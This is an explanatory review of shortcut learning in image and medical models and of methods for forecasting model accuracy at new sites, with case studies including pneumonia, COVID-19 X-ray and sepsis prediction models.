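They repeated the test on altered versions of the effusion data and on two other tasks. In the table, a positive correlation means that models with more information about the attribute treated patients more unequally.

| Task | Attribute | Rank correlation | *p* |
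|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | Age | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, age gap between sick and healthy widened to 11 years | Age | 0.67 | < 0.001 |
| Effusion, ages matched | Age | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart | Race | 0.47 | < 0.001 |
| Acne | Age | 0.18 | 0.07 |

After Brown and colleagues widened the age gap, removing age information roughly halved the inequality and only slightly reduced overall performance. On the original effusion data, removing it made the models slightly fairer but also less accurate. For enlarged hearts, some models with less information about race were fairer than the original and just as accurate.

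The acne models were much less sensitive in older patients, and their features contained a lot of age information, but varying that information had no clear effect. Brown and colleagues conclude that the main cause was something other than a shortcut, such as acne looking different in older people. The evidence that acne differs from effusion in this respect is thin. The correlation for acne (0.18) is close to the one they treat as evidence of a shortcut for effusion (0.22), and the two fall on either side of the usual threshold for significance.

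There is better evidence that a network can encode an attribute without using it unfairly. Among effusion models from which age could be recovered about equally well, performance differed by about 1.6% per decade of age after training on the matched data and by 47% after training on the data with the widened gap. Finding age in a model's features therefore doesn't establish that age causes its errors.

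All these comparisons used held-out images from the same sources as the training data. They show which inequalities a shortcut caused in that data, but the correlation between age and disease may differ at another hospital.

### Demographic shortcuts at other hospitals

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, covering four diagnostic tasks and four ways of grouping patients by age, race and sex. They trained some models in the ordinary way and others with methods meant to remove demographic shortcuts. One of these methods, adversarial training, penalises features from which a second network can recover the patient's group. The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from five other collections, in the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

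For disease detection, the measure of unfairness was the difference between two groups in the share of sick patients a model missed. In Boston, ordinary models for detecting enlarged hearts had a gap of about 20 percentage points between patients over 80 and those under 40. Models trained to remove the shortcut closed the gap with similar overall performance, but other measures got worse. For example, when recognising healthy X-rays, models with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger differences between groups in how well predicted probabilities matched actual outcomes.

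Overall performance in Boston was a good guide to overall performance elsewhere, as accuracy on the line would suggest, but fairness in Boston did not reliably predict fairness elsewhere. Yang and colleagues compared models within each of the 16 combinations of task and patient grouping. In five, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak. The correlation ranged at least from 0.98, for effusion and age, to −0.50, for collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race.

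A gap between groups can also first appear at a new site. One ordinary model, trained on X-rays from Stanford to recognise healthy patients, treated men and women almost equally there. On the Boston data, the share of ill patients it wrongly classified as healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and only 0.8 for men. Testing the model at Stanford would not have revealed this disparity.

Removing demographic information helped on average. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and grouping, choosing the model whose features contained the least demographic information gave smaller gaps than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Adversarial training gave the smallest average gap of the methods tested. The reported *p*-values, some below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, overstate this evidence. A rank test on 42 results from each of two methods can't produce values that small, so the calculation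 probably treated repeated resamples of the same results as new data.

Brown and colleagues found that demographic information in a network is a poor guide to its fairness, but they and Yang and colleagues made different comparisons. Brown and colleagues' starkest contrast was between models trained on different versions of the data, where the same amount of age information could be harmless or harmful. Yang and colleagues compared models trained on the same data, and among these, more demographic information usually went with larger fairness gaps.

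### Retraining with balanced groups

Two well-known remedies change how much each group of images counts in training, without altering the images. Both require images labelled by group, such as waterbirds photographed on land. One of them, group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), gives extra weight to the groups on which the model has recently had the highest loss. A model that classifies Waterbirds images by background then gains little from getting the common combinations of bird and background right. Large networks can still memorise examples of the rare combinations, so the method also needs strong regularisation.

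Last-layer retraining, or deep feature reweighting, refits only the final layer of a trained network, using equal numbers of images from each group. It assumes that the network already detects the bird's shape but gives the background too much weight. The results of Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest that this is only partly true on Waterbirds, since about a third of the extra error remained with a clean final layer. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* summarises the original results, in which group-robust training significantly improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and last-layer retraining, using a balanced set a quarter the size of the training data, did about as well.

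The researchers in the reproducibility study then tried these remedies with far less data. For most datasets, they used 800 training images, with eight in each of the rarest groups. They applied each method to the same trained network. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new images. In the first four rows, the spurious feature matched the class in 98% of training images.

| Task (spurious feature) | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining | Group-robust training | Counterfactual images |
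|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright or dark square | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Smiling (strength of a watermark) | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair (gender) | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Tumour in tissue (hospital's stain colour) | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| The same, spurious feature skewed in one class only | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 36.2% |
| Stage of ovarian follicle (its size) | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

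The method in the last column alters each image until the network's prediction changes, then uses a teacher to check whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. This method most consistently had the best accuracy averaged over the groups, but unlike the others, it had the help of a teacher, a network that the researchers had trained on balanced data to stand in for a human expert.

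Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage because the researchers reused training images for the balanced set to keep the comparison equal. The method's inventors recommend using images that the network has not seen. In most cases the network already classified all of the reused images correctly, so there was almost nothing left to learn from them. The method did much better on the follicles, where each group contributed 93 images and the network still got some of them wrong.

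With eight examples of a rare group, a method may fail to remove the shortcut. The uneven results therefore don't show that the shortcut was harmless where a remedy failed. The successes are more informative. In the fourth row, group-robust training raised accuracy on the worst group of tissue images from 9% to 54%, which is strong evidence that reliance on the hospital's stain colour had caused many of the errors. But both hospitals in that test had also supplied training images, so the result doesn't measure accuracy at a third hospital with a different stain.

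### Different shifts need different remedies

A new hospital can differ from the old ones in several ways at once. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, separated three of them and trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six datasets. For the cow classifier, their three shifts would be as follows:

- **Spurious correlation.** Most cows in the training photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand, but in use the animal and the background are unrelated.
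- **Low-data drift.** Few training photographs of either animal show snow, but snow is common in use.
- **Unseen data.** No training photographs show snow, but some do in use.

The first shift changes how the label depends on the background, and the other two change how often each background occurs. Only the first requires a correlation between background and animal in training. A classifier with no preference for grass or sand could still fail in snow because it had never learned what animals look like there.

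The methods ranked differently under different shifts. Under spurious correlation, the most consistent improvement came from training a second network to redraw each image with a different value of the unwanted attribute, such as moving a cow from grass to sand. Under low-data drift, it came from pretraining on ImageNet. Wiles and colleagues found larger gains over ordinary training than DomainBed had, but no method was best across all datasets and shifts, and they saw no easy way to choose one in advance. An engineer who removes a shortcut has prepared the model for one kind of change, but the next site may differ in another way.

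### From a removal test to a new site

If removing a shortcut lowers the error on a test, and nothing else relevant has changed, the shortcut caused that part of the error. The stretched scores come closest to meeting this condition, because the researchers changed only the inputs and knew that the right answers stayed the same. Retraining a network isolates the shortcut less well, because a new penalty or a new weighting of the groups can also change other features.

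Even a perfect removal test shows a shortcut's effect only on the data tested. In Li's example, replacing the learned model with the core rule cuts the error from 65% to 22.5% at the site where the shortcut is reversed, but raises it from 15% to 22.5% at the site where the shortcut is only a little weaker. A test at the first site would correctly identify the shortcut as a cause of errors there, but would not justify expecting an improvement at the second.

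Tests for shortcuts usually resemble the first site more than the second. Wiles and colleagues made every combination of attributes equally common in their test data, and most test sets in the reproducibility study contained equal numbers from each group. In Li's model, this amounts to setting the shortcut's correlation to 0. A model that has adopted the shortcut is then wrong half the time, and the core rule is wrong 22.5% of the time. Such a test is good for detecting reliance on a shortcut, but it removes the correlation by design, while a forecast for a real site would have to establish that the correlation will disappear there.

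How much the correlation can weaken before the shortcut does harm also depends on how good the alternative is. In Li's example the core rule is mediocre, so the shortcut's accuracy can fall from 90% to 77.5% before the core rule overtakes it. Model B, the cow classifier that ignores the background, is a much better alternative, so Model A falls behind it when fewer than about 95% of the animals stand on their usual background. A farmer choosing between the two would find it more useful to count how many animals stand on their usual background than to get further proof that Model A uses a shortcut.

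## Forecasts made before deployment and how well they did

Counting the animals at the farm gives a useful forecast only because someone already suspects that the model relies on the background. Usually nobody has a full list of the features a model relies on or labels from the new site. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of failure in information available before deployment: the record of training, the training data, the model's internal activity and unlabelled examples from the new site. The engineer already has the held-out score, so these methods are useful only if they give better forecasts than that score does.

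### Warning signs during training

A forecast based only on training-side evidence has to assume something about the deployment site, because the same model can succeed at one site and fail at another, as Hongmin Li's example showed. In *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, Monin (2026) assumed that a known shortcut would disappear and tried to forecast when during training its absence would begin to matter. The task was to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Every training image had a coloured pixel in one corner that revealed the label, and the shifted images lacked it. In many runs, accuracy on the two kinds of image rose together for a long time before diverging. Monin counted a run as failing once the accuracy gap exceeded five percentage points and stayed above that level for at least 81 of the next 90 training steps.

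Monin recorded nine quantities at each step, including the loss, the size of the weight changes, the network's confidence and its entropy (how evenly it spreads probability over the answers). A logistic regression used each quantity's latest value, and its mean, standard deviation and slope over the past 100 steps, to estimate the probability that failure would begin within the next 200. Half of the test cases came shortly before a failure and half came earlier, so guessing would score 50%.

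| Inputs to the forecast | New runs of the same network | A different architecture |
|---|---|---|
| All nine quantities | 74% | 58% |
| Confidence and entropy only | 66% | 65% |
| Weights and gradients only | 65% | 38% |
| Number of steps so far | 50% | 50% |

In runs that never failed, the full version raised a false alarm at 3% of steps, compared with at least 75% for a version that used only the latest values. That is still about 350 steps in a run of 12,000. The second architecture has no false-alarm rate because all of its runs failed.

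The forecast is that, if the pixel disappears, the run will soon start to lose accuracy. Once the regression has been fitted, the forecast needs only training data, but Monin used the shifted images to find out when earlier runs had failed, and left out runs that failed within the first 500 steps. Monin did not test a forecast based on accuracy alone. Removing both loss and accuracy from the inputs lowered the score only from 74% to 71%, so most of the signal probably came from the other inputs, although confidence carries some of the same information. The regression had no information about the pixel, so its success doesn't show that knowing the shortcut helps predict failure. It is unknown whether the method would work with larger networks, or with a shortcut that is usually but not always right.

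### Scrambled medical data

Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, started from a suspected mechanism. Hospitals often examine their sicker patients on particular machines or with particular settings, so a model can learn to diagnose from the overall brightness of an image. The researchers assumed that such cues would not carry over to other hospitals, whereas the structure of the image would, and estimated how much of a model's score depended on the cues:

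1. They trained a model in the ordinary way and recorded its held-out score.
2. They shuffled the pixels within each image at random, which destroys the anatomy but keeps the mix of bright and dark pixels, and trained the same kind of model on the result. For heart traces they shuffled the time points, and for clinical notes the words and letters.
3. They subtracted the shuffled model's score from the ordinary one and added 0.5, the score for guessing.

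The score is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it. For one set of chest X-rays from Boston, the forecast was 0.85 − 0.63 + 0.5, or about 0.72, and the model scored 0.73 at Stanford. The table gives seven of the 11 pairs of training and outside datasets. The paper's forecasts use unrounded figures.

| Data | Held-out | Shuffled | Forecast | Outside site |
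|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, Boston to Stanford | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chest X-rays, Stanford to Boston | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| X-rays for COVID-19 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CT scans for lung disease | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Heart traces | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Lung sounds | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Discharge notes, for readmission | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

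Across the 11 pairs, the forecast missed the outside score by an average of 0.046, and the held-out score missed it by 0.167. The forecast was closer in eight pairs, tied in one and further off in two. The average makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the outside scores all lay between 0.58 and 0.77. Guessing 0.70 every time would have missed by only 0.056, though nobody could have known that number in advance. The ordering of the scores is better evidence. The forecasts correlated with the outside scores at about 0.7, while the held-out scores correlated with them at about −0.3. These figures are rough because the pairs share datasets and cover different tasks, but here a hypothesis about the mechanism predicted the outside scores better than held-out accuracy did.

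The heart traces show a weakness in the method. A high score on shuffled data shows that a shortcut is available, but not that the ordinary model uses it. A model that ignored brightness would receive the same deduction as one that depended on it. The method also can't detect shortcuts that consist of a shape without a distinctive brightness, because shuffling destroys them.

The forecast is also the same for every outside site. The Boston model was forecast to score 0.73 on both Stanford's data and a national collection, and it scored 0.76 on the national collection. The forecast is best read as applying only to sites where the cues in the shuffled data stop working. Ong Ly and colleagues checked this condition by testing the shuffled models on shuffled data from the outside sites, where the models averaged 0.52, close to guessing. But some shortcuts carry over. *AI for radiographic COVID-19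 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warns that the same shortcuts may work at outside sites, so a good score there doesn't prove that a model has avoided them.

### The geometry of a network's features

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, looked for signs of failure without proposing a particular shortcut. Just before its final layer, a network represents each image as a list of numbers, so the images of one class form a cloud of points. The researchers measured how many dimensions the network needs to keep these clouds apart. If *N* is the smallest number of dimensions into which one can project the points at random and still separate the classes at least half the time, then:

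*N* = *PD* / (*Ψ*(1 + 1/*R*²))

Here *P* is the number of classes and *R* is the spread of a cloud relative to its centre. *D*, the effective dimension, is roughly the number of directions of variation within a cloud that matter for separating the classes. *Ψ*, the utility, ranges from 0 to 1 and is low when the network has compressed the clouds without making them much easier to separate. Reducing *D* makes the training classes easier to tell apart, but Chou and colleagues suspected that too much compression leaves a network with too few features for anything else.

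They tested this on new classes by freezing each network, training a new final layer on labelled images of those classes, and measuring its accuracy. Failure here means that the features suit the new task badly, which is different from a cow classifier failing on cows in a new place. Among networks trained on CIFAR-10 to similar held-out accuracy, those with higher *D* and *Ψ* generally did better on new classes. Held-out accuracy predicted performance on those classes only weakly.

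The researchers then applied the finding to 20 public architectures trained on ImageNet. Each had an older and a newer set of weights, and the newer set always had higher ImageNet accuracy. If one set had clearly higher values of both *D* and *Ψ*, they predicted that it would do better on nine other tasks, such as identifying flowers, cars and skin lesions. Otherwise they made no prediction. For one network in the RegNet family, the newer weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 80.1% to 82.7% but lowered accuracy at identifying types of aircraft from 41.8% to 28.0%. The researchers had correctly predicted from *D* and *Ψ* that the older weights would do better.

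The paper's text reports verdicts on 15 of the 20 pairs, but its table lists 14, and 14 fits its total of 126 comparisons. The verdicts were right in 92 of the 126, or 73%. Chou and colleagues compare this with 37% for held-out accuracy, but that figure matches 67 correct out of 180, the total for all 20 pairs. Choosing by held-out accuracy would have been right in about a third of the same 126 comparisons.

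Thirteen of the 14 verdicts were for the older weights, and always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, or 67%. That simple rule differs from the geometry-based verdicts on only one architecture, a Wide ResNet, where the verdict was for the newer weights and was right on eight of nine tasks. The verdicts were right on only one of nine tasks for one large vision transformer and four of nine for another. The geometry also had some value in showing when to make no prediction, since each set of weights seems to have won about half the comparisons on the six undecided pairs.

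These are unconditional predictions, but only about which of two models will do better. An engineer who needs 90% accuracy can't use them to tell whether either model will reach it.

### Unlabelled examples from the new site

A farm can photograph its animals long before anyone labels the pictures. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to use such pictures to estimate the line that relates held-out accuracy to accuracy elsewhere. Agreement is the share of examples on which two models give the same answer, and measuring it requires no labels. When neural networks had accuracy on the line, their agreement also followed a line, with nearly the same slope and offset. This gives a forecast in four steps:

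1. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees on held-out data and on unlabelled data from the new site.
2. Rescale these shares with the probit transform.
3. Fit a straight line to the rescaled shares.
4. Use the line to convert each network's held-out accuracy into a forecast for the new site.

Suppose one pair of cow classifiers agrees on 84.1% of held-out photographs and 69.1% of the farm's, and another pair agrees on 93.3% and 84.1%. On a probit scale, the line through these two points has a slope of 1 and an offset of −0.5. Applying the same line to accuracy, a network with 97.7% held-out accuracy should score 93.3% at the farm. This matches the earlier forecast, which required labelled results.

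A more accurate version also uses the agreement of the particular networks concerned. Let *h*₁ and *h*₂ be the rescaled held-out accuracies of two networks, *g* their rescaled agreement on held-out data and *g*′ their rescaled agreement at the new site. Their unknown rescaled accuracies there, *a*₁ and *a*₂, should satisfy:

(*a*₁ + *a*₂)/2 = *g*′ + slope × ((*h*₁ + *h*₂)/2 − *g*)

Three networks form three pairs, which is enough to solve for all three accuracies. Saved copies from different stages of a single training run can replace separate networks, with somewhat larger errors.

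*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposed average thresholded confidence, a method that needs only one model. The engineer sets a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out examples below it equals the held-out error rate. The forecast error rate at the new site is the share of unlabelled examples there that fall below the same threshold. For a model with a 4% held-out error rate, 4% of the held-out photographs fall below the threshold. If 25% of the farm's photographs fall below it, the forecast accuracy at the farm is 75%.

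Baek and colleagues compared the two methods. The table gives average errors in percentage points, using the more accurate version of the agreement method.

| Shifted data | R² of the agreement line | Agreement method | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs matching CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| New photographs matching ImageNet | 0.993 | 2.06 | 1.14 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.996 | 1.45 | 1.78 |
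| Satellite images from later years | 0.995 | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.424 | 4.95 | 12.12 |
| Tissue slides, Camelyon17 | 0.226 | 5.47 | 11.93 |

Both methods clearly forecast accuracy better than the held-out score does. On the accuracy line that Baek and colleagues fitted for ImageNet, a network with 76% held-out accuracy scores about 64% on the new photographs, so its held-out score would be 12 points too high as a forecast. Neither method uses information about what causes the drop in accuracy. Both forecast an accuracy and not just a ranking, so they come closest to the unconditional predictions that the coastal farm needs.

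Both did worse on tissue slides and wildlife cameras, where a forecast would be most valuable. The agreement method gives some warning of this, because an engineer can see from the unlabelled data that agreement does not follow a line. It would give no warning if all the networks shared a shortcut. If the backgrounds at a site were reversed, classifiers that rely entirely on background would agree on every photograph and all be wrong.

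### When confidence reveals a shortcut

The threshold method can forecast a failure caused by a shortcut without identifying the shortcut. Garg and colleagues proved this for a simple classifier with one reliable feature and one spurious feature. For example, a cow classifier might use shape as the reliable feature and background as the spurious one. Shape contributes between 1 and 5 units in favour of the right answer, with every value equally likely. The usual background adds 2 units, and any other background subtracts 2.

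On the usual background, the total lies between 3 and 7, so the classifier is always right. On an unusual background, it lies between −1 and 3, and the classifier is wrong on the quarter of photographs where the total is negative. Confidence depends on the absolute value of the total. A quarter of the photographs with unusual backgrounds have a total between −0.5 and 0.5, so the threshold should be 0.5.

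| | Unusual backgrounds | True error | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out photographs | 5% | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| Coastal farm | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Coastal farm, with shape worth only 1 to 2 units | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The forecast stays correct however common unusual backgrounds become. It is wrong in the last row because shape is harder to see, perhaps because of fog. The total on an unusual background then lies between −1 and 0, so the classifier is wrong every time, but only half of those errors have low enough confidence to be counted in the forecast.

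Garg and colleagues found a similar weakness with real images. On four datasets that grouped ImageNet classes into broader categories, the forecast's average error was 4 to 10 points when the test images showed familiar subtypes and 7 to 18 points when they showed new ones. Other methods did worse on the new subtypes.

They also proved that no method can work for every shift. The training data and the unlabelled examples determine a model's accuracy only if some further assumption fixes how probable each label is for each input. If a clinic sends more photographs of irregular lesions than the training set contained, it may be seeing more melanomas or photographing more irregular moles. The unlabelled photographs fit both explanations, but the model's error rate differs between them.

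### Attention patterns and unseen strings

An engineer might avoid this problem by finding out which rule the model has learned. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues tested this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), using 270 small transformers, the architecture behind most language models. The models had to accept properly nested strings of brackets, like "(())", and reject strings with unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so they could succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings. The researchers then tested them on strings like "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested.

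The researchers tried to forecast which rule a model would follow by examining its attention heads, the components that set how much weight the model gives to each earlier symbol. They called a head hierarchical if its attention at the end of a familiar string distinguished the places where too many brackets had closed from the rest. Among the models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head went on to reject most of the badly nested strings. About a third of the models that rejected most of these strings had no such head.

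Li and colleagues also made forecasts for models they had not used to build the forecasting rule. Each score below is the probability that the forecast ranks a model that follows the nesting rule above one that doesn't.

| Basis of the forecast | Familiar training settings | Unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
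| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the researchers had seen other models with the same settings, knowing the settings was more useful for forecasting than looking inside the model. For new settings, knowing them was little better than guessing, but the internal patterns still helped. Held-out accuracy could not have helped in either case, because the researchers had designed the task so that every model would pass. The forecasts were conditional on badly nested strings appearing, and they required knowing both candidate rules, which an engineer with a photograph classifier usually wouldn't know. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting such failures as a significant challenge for interpretability research.

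A pattern can predict which rule a model will follow without being the mechanism behind it. Li and colleagues flattened the models' attention so that it fell equally on all earlier symbols. This made models follow the nesting rule more often if their heads had shown one version of the hierarchical pattern on the new strings, so those heads had been suppressing the rule they helped to predict.

### Markers without mechanisms

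Chou and colleagues argue that prediction without a known mechanism is respectable and has a long history in medicine. Doctors linked cholesterol to heart disease well before anyone had mapped how the body processes fats. Similarly, researchers could look for measurements that reliably precede a model's failure, test them on new models, and work out the mechanism later. The bracket experiment supports this argument, because a pattern predicted behaviour that it did not cause. The methods based on agreement and confidence also support it, because they forecast accuracy to within one or two percentage points on several distribution shifts without any account of why models fail.

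The best reply is that a marker is itself only a correlation, and can stop holding in new conditions just as grass can stop indicating cows. In Chou and colleagues' experiments, compressed features were associated with poor transfer to new classes, but held-out accuracy was the best predictor of performance on corrupted images of the original classes. Monin's forecast from weights and gradients did worse than chance on a second architecture. Knowing why a marker works would improve the chances of predicting where it will stop working. Li and colleagues also cite a study by Huang and colleagues (2025) in which internal features that caused a language model's behaviour predicted its errors under simulated shifts better than features that did not cause it.

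This reply is persuasive about new conditions, but mechanisms can change there too. In the bracket models, flattening the attention hardly affected accuracy on familiar strings but often had a large effect on unfamiliar ones. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.24, so testing the mechanism only on familiar strings would have revealed little about its role on unfamiliar ones. The forecast for the heart traces was wrong by 0.18 even though it was based on a plausible mechanism.

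An engineer with unlabelled photographs from the farm could sensibly start with the agreement method, because it has a good record and a check that needs no labels. The check can't detect a shortcut that all the networks share, such as using the background to recognise cows. To find that shortcut, someone still has to suspect it and test the networks on a few photographs of cows on sand.

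## What was known before deployed systems failed

Six documented cases, five from medicine and one from driving, show what reasons people had to suspect a flaw in a model, and when they had them. Only the sepsis model, the eye-screening system and the self-driving car were in use when their problems appeared. Of the other three models, developers kept one out of use, and researchers built two to study a suspected flaw.

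### Asthma and the risk of dying of pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a multi-institution project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that a neural network was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the same ranking score that Ong Ly and colleagues used, where guessing scores 0.5. The project still chose logistic regression for use on patients.

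The reason was a third model, which was less accurate than the network but consisted of readable rules. One of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of dying of pneumonia. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. If hospitals had used the rule to decide whom to send home, they would have stopped giving patients with asthma the intensive care that kept their death rate low.

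This is a structural mismatch in which using the model changes the relationship between input and label. The rule would have improved accuracy on a held-out test, and also on a test at any other hospital that treated asthma the same way. A close linear relationship between the two accuracies would therefore not have revealed the problem. Someone noticed it because the rule was readable and they knew why it held.

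The developers could have repaired the network's treatment of asthma, for instance by removing that feature, but they held the network back because they couldn't tell what else like this it had learned. Their caution looks reasonable in hindsight. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used data on 14,199 patients from the same project to fit a model whose individual terms can be plotted and read. This model also learned the asthma pattern, and it predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too received earlier or more aggressive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the original network probably learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease, which nobody noticed because the rule-based model hadn't learned them.

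Nobody ran the trial that would have shown how many patients the network would harm, so this forecast of failure was never tested.

### Pneumonia and the hospital's mark on the X-ray

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Pneumonia was labeled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and only 1.2% of the NIH ones. A second network correctly identified which of the two hospitals an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most parts of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

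Anyone with the label counts could have seen before training that a model could score well just by identifying the hospital. About 91.5% of the held-out images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, as did about 20.2% of those without it. A model that used only the hospital, ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, would have an AUC of 0.5 + (0.915 − 0.202)/2, or about 0.86, counting ties as half. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a model, though they ran this check only after outside review of their analysis.

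The researchers also varied the cause directly by drawing five equal-sized training sets, each with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall, and changing only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Held-out AUC | Indiana AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
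| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |

The five models' ranking at Indiana is the exact reverse of their held-out ranking, so an engineer who chose the model with the best held-out score would have picked the one that did worst at Indiana. The Indiana set contained only 39 images with pneumonia, so each score there is uncertain. The reversal across all five models is better evidence than the gap between any two, although all five were tested on the same 39 pneumonia images.

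The original fall from 0.931 to 0.815 is harder to interpret. The pooled network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, so much of the 0.931 came from telling the hospitals apart. But its 0.815 at Indiana was higher than the score there of a network trained only at Mount Sinai (0.756) or only at NIH (0.725). A forecaster who had seen the label counts would have been right to predict a score below 0.931 at other hospitals but, on these figures, wrong to advise Indiana against using the pooled network.

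### COVID-19 and two sources of images

Two years later, several teams made the same mistake in a more extreme form. They trained networks to detect COVID-19 using positive X-rays from one collection and negative X-rays from another, so any systematic difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes networks trained this way on 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications, and 112,120 images from a single American hospital. These networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

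There is good evidence that shortcut learning caused the loss of performance on outside images. When the researchers swapped the markers that identify the left or right side of the body, the networks' predictions shifted towards the collection the marker came from. The shift was larger than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Simpler networks lost as much performance, which is evidence against excess complexity as the cause. The loss also persisted when the researchers counted an outside image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it, so a change in what the label meant does not explain the loss.

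The flaw was visible in how the teams had assembled their data. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* (2021) reports that most published models used negative images from a collection of x-rays of children aged one to five, so a network could have done well by telling children from adults. Zech and colleagues had already described the general mechanism in 2018, which is some evidence against the sceptics' view that people name shortcuts only after a failure.

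The forecasts were less accurate where the flaw was less obvious. The researchers had expected fewer spurious correlations in a second dataset, whose positive and negative images both came from one region of Spain, but networks trained on it also did well on held-out images and poorly elsewhere.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that test datasets for particular cues, such as image sharpness and contrast. The networks detected both cues in COVIDx, an early public dataset, and neither in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. A dataset that passes these tests may still contain cues that no one has built a detector for. One of the three curated datasets had supplied the positive images for the Spanish dataset, whose problem came from combining those images with negative ones from elsewhere.

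### Sepsis alerts that followed the doctors

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a maker of health record software, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues published an outside validation in 2021. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model had an AUC of 0.63, lower than previously reported, and caught 33% of cases. Only 12% of its alerts were for patients who had sepsis.

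Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, looked for the cause in 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Doctors often start treatment before a patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. In 85% of cases in this study, they had ordered antibiotics, fluids or relevant tests before that point. The researchers therefore scored the model three times, each time with an earlier cut-off.

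| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of stays, so in the last row an alert was no more informative than picking a patient at random. Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage, meaning that the model was using signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Some of the fall may also be because the model has fewer test results early in a stay. The two causes would be hard to separate completely, because ordering a test is itself a sign of suspicion.

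This is causally similar to the surgical ink in photographs of moles, because in both cases a doctor's suspicion leaves a trace in the record. An ordinary held-out test would have missed the failure, because the held-out records contain the same traces. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, list the use of antibiotics as an input among the likely reasons for the poor results. Epic knew the model's inputs from the start. Anyone with a list of them could have asked which ones appear in a record only after a doctor has become concerned and then, as Kamran and colleagues did, rescored the model without the predictions made after that point.

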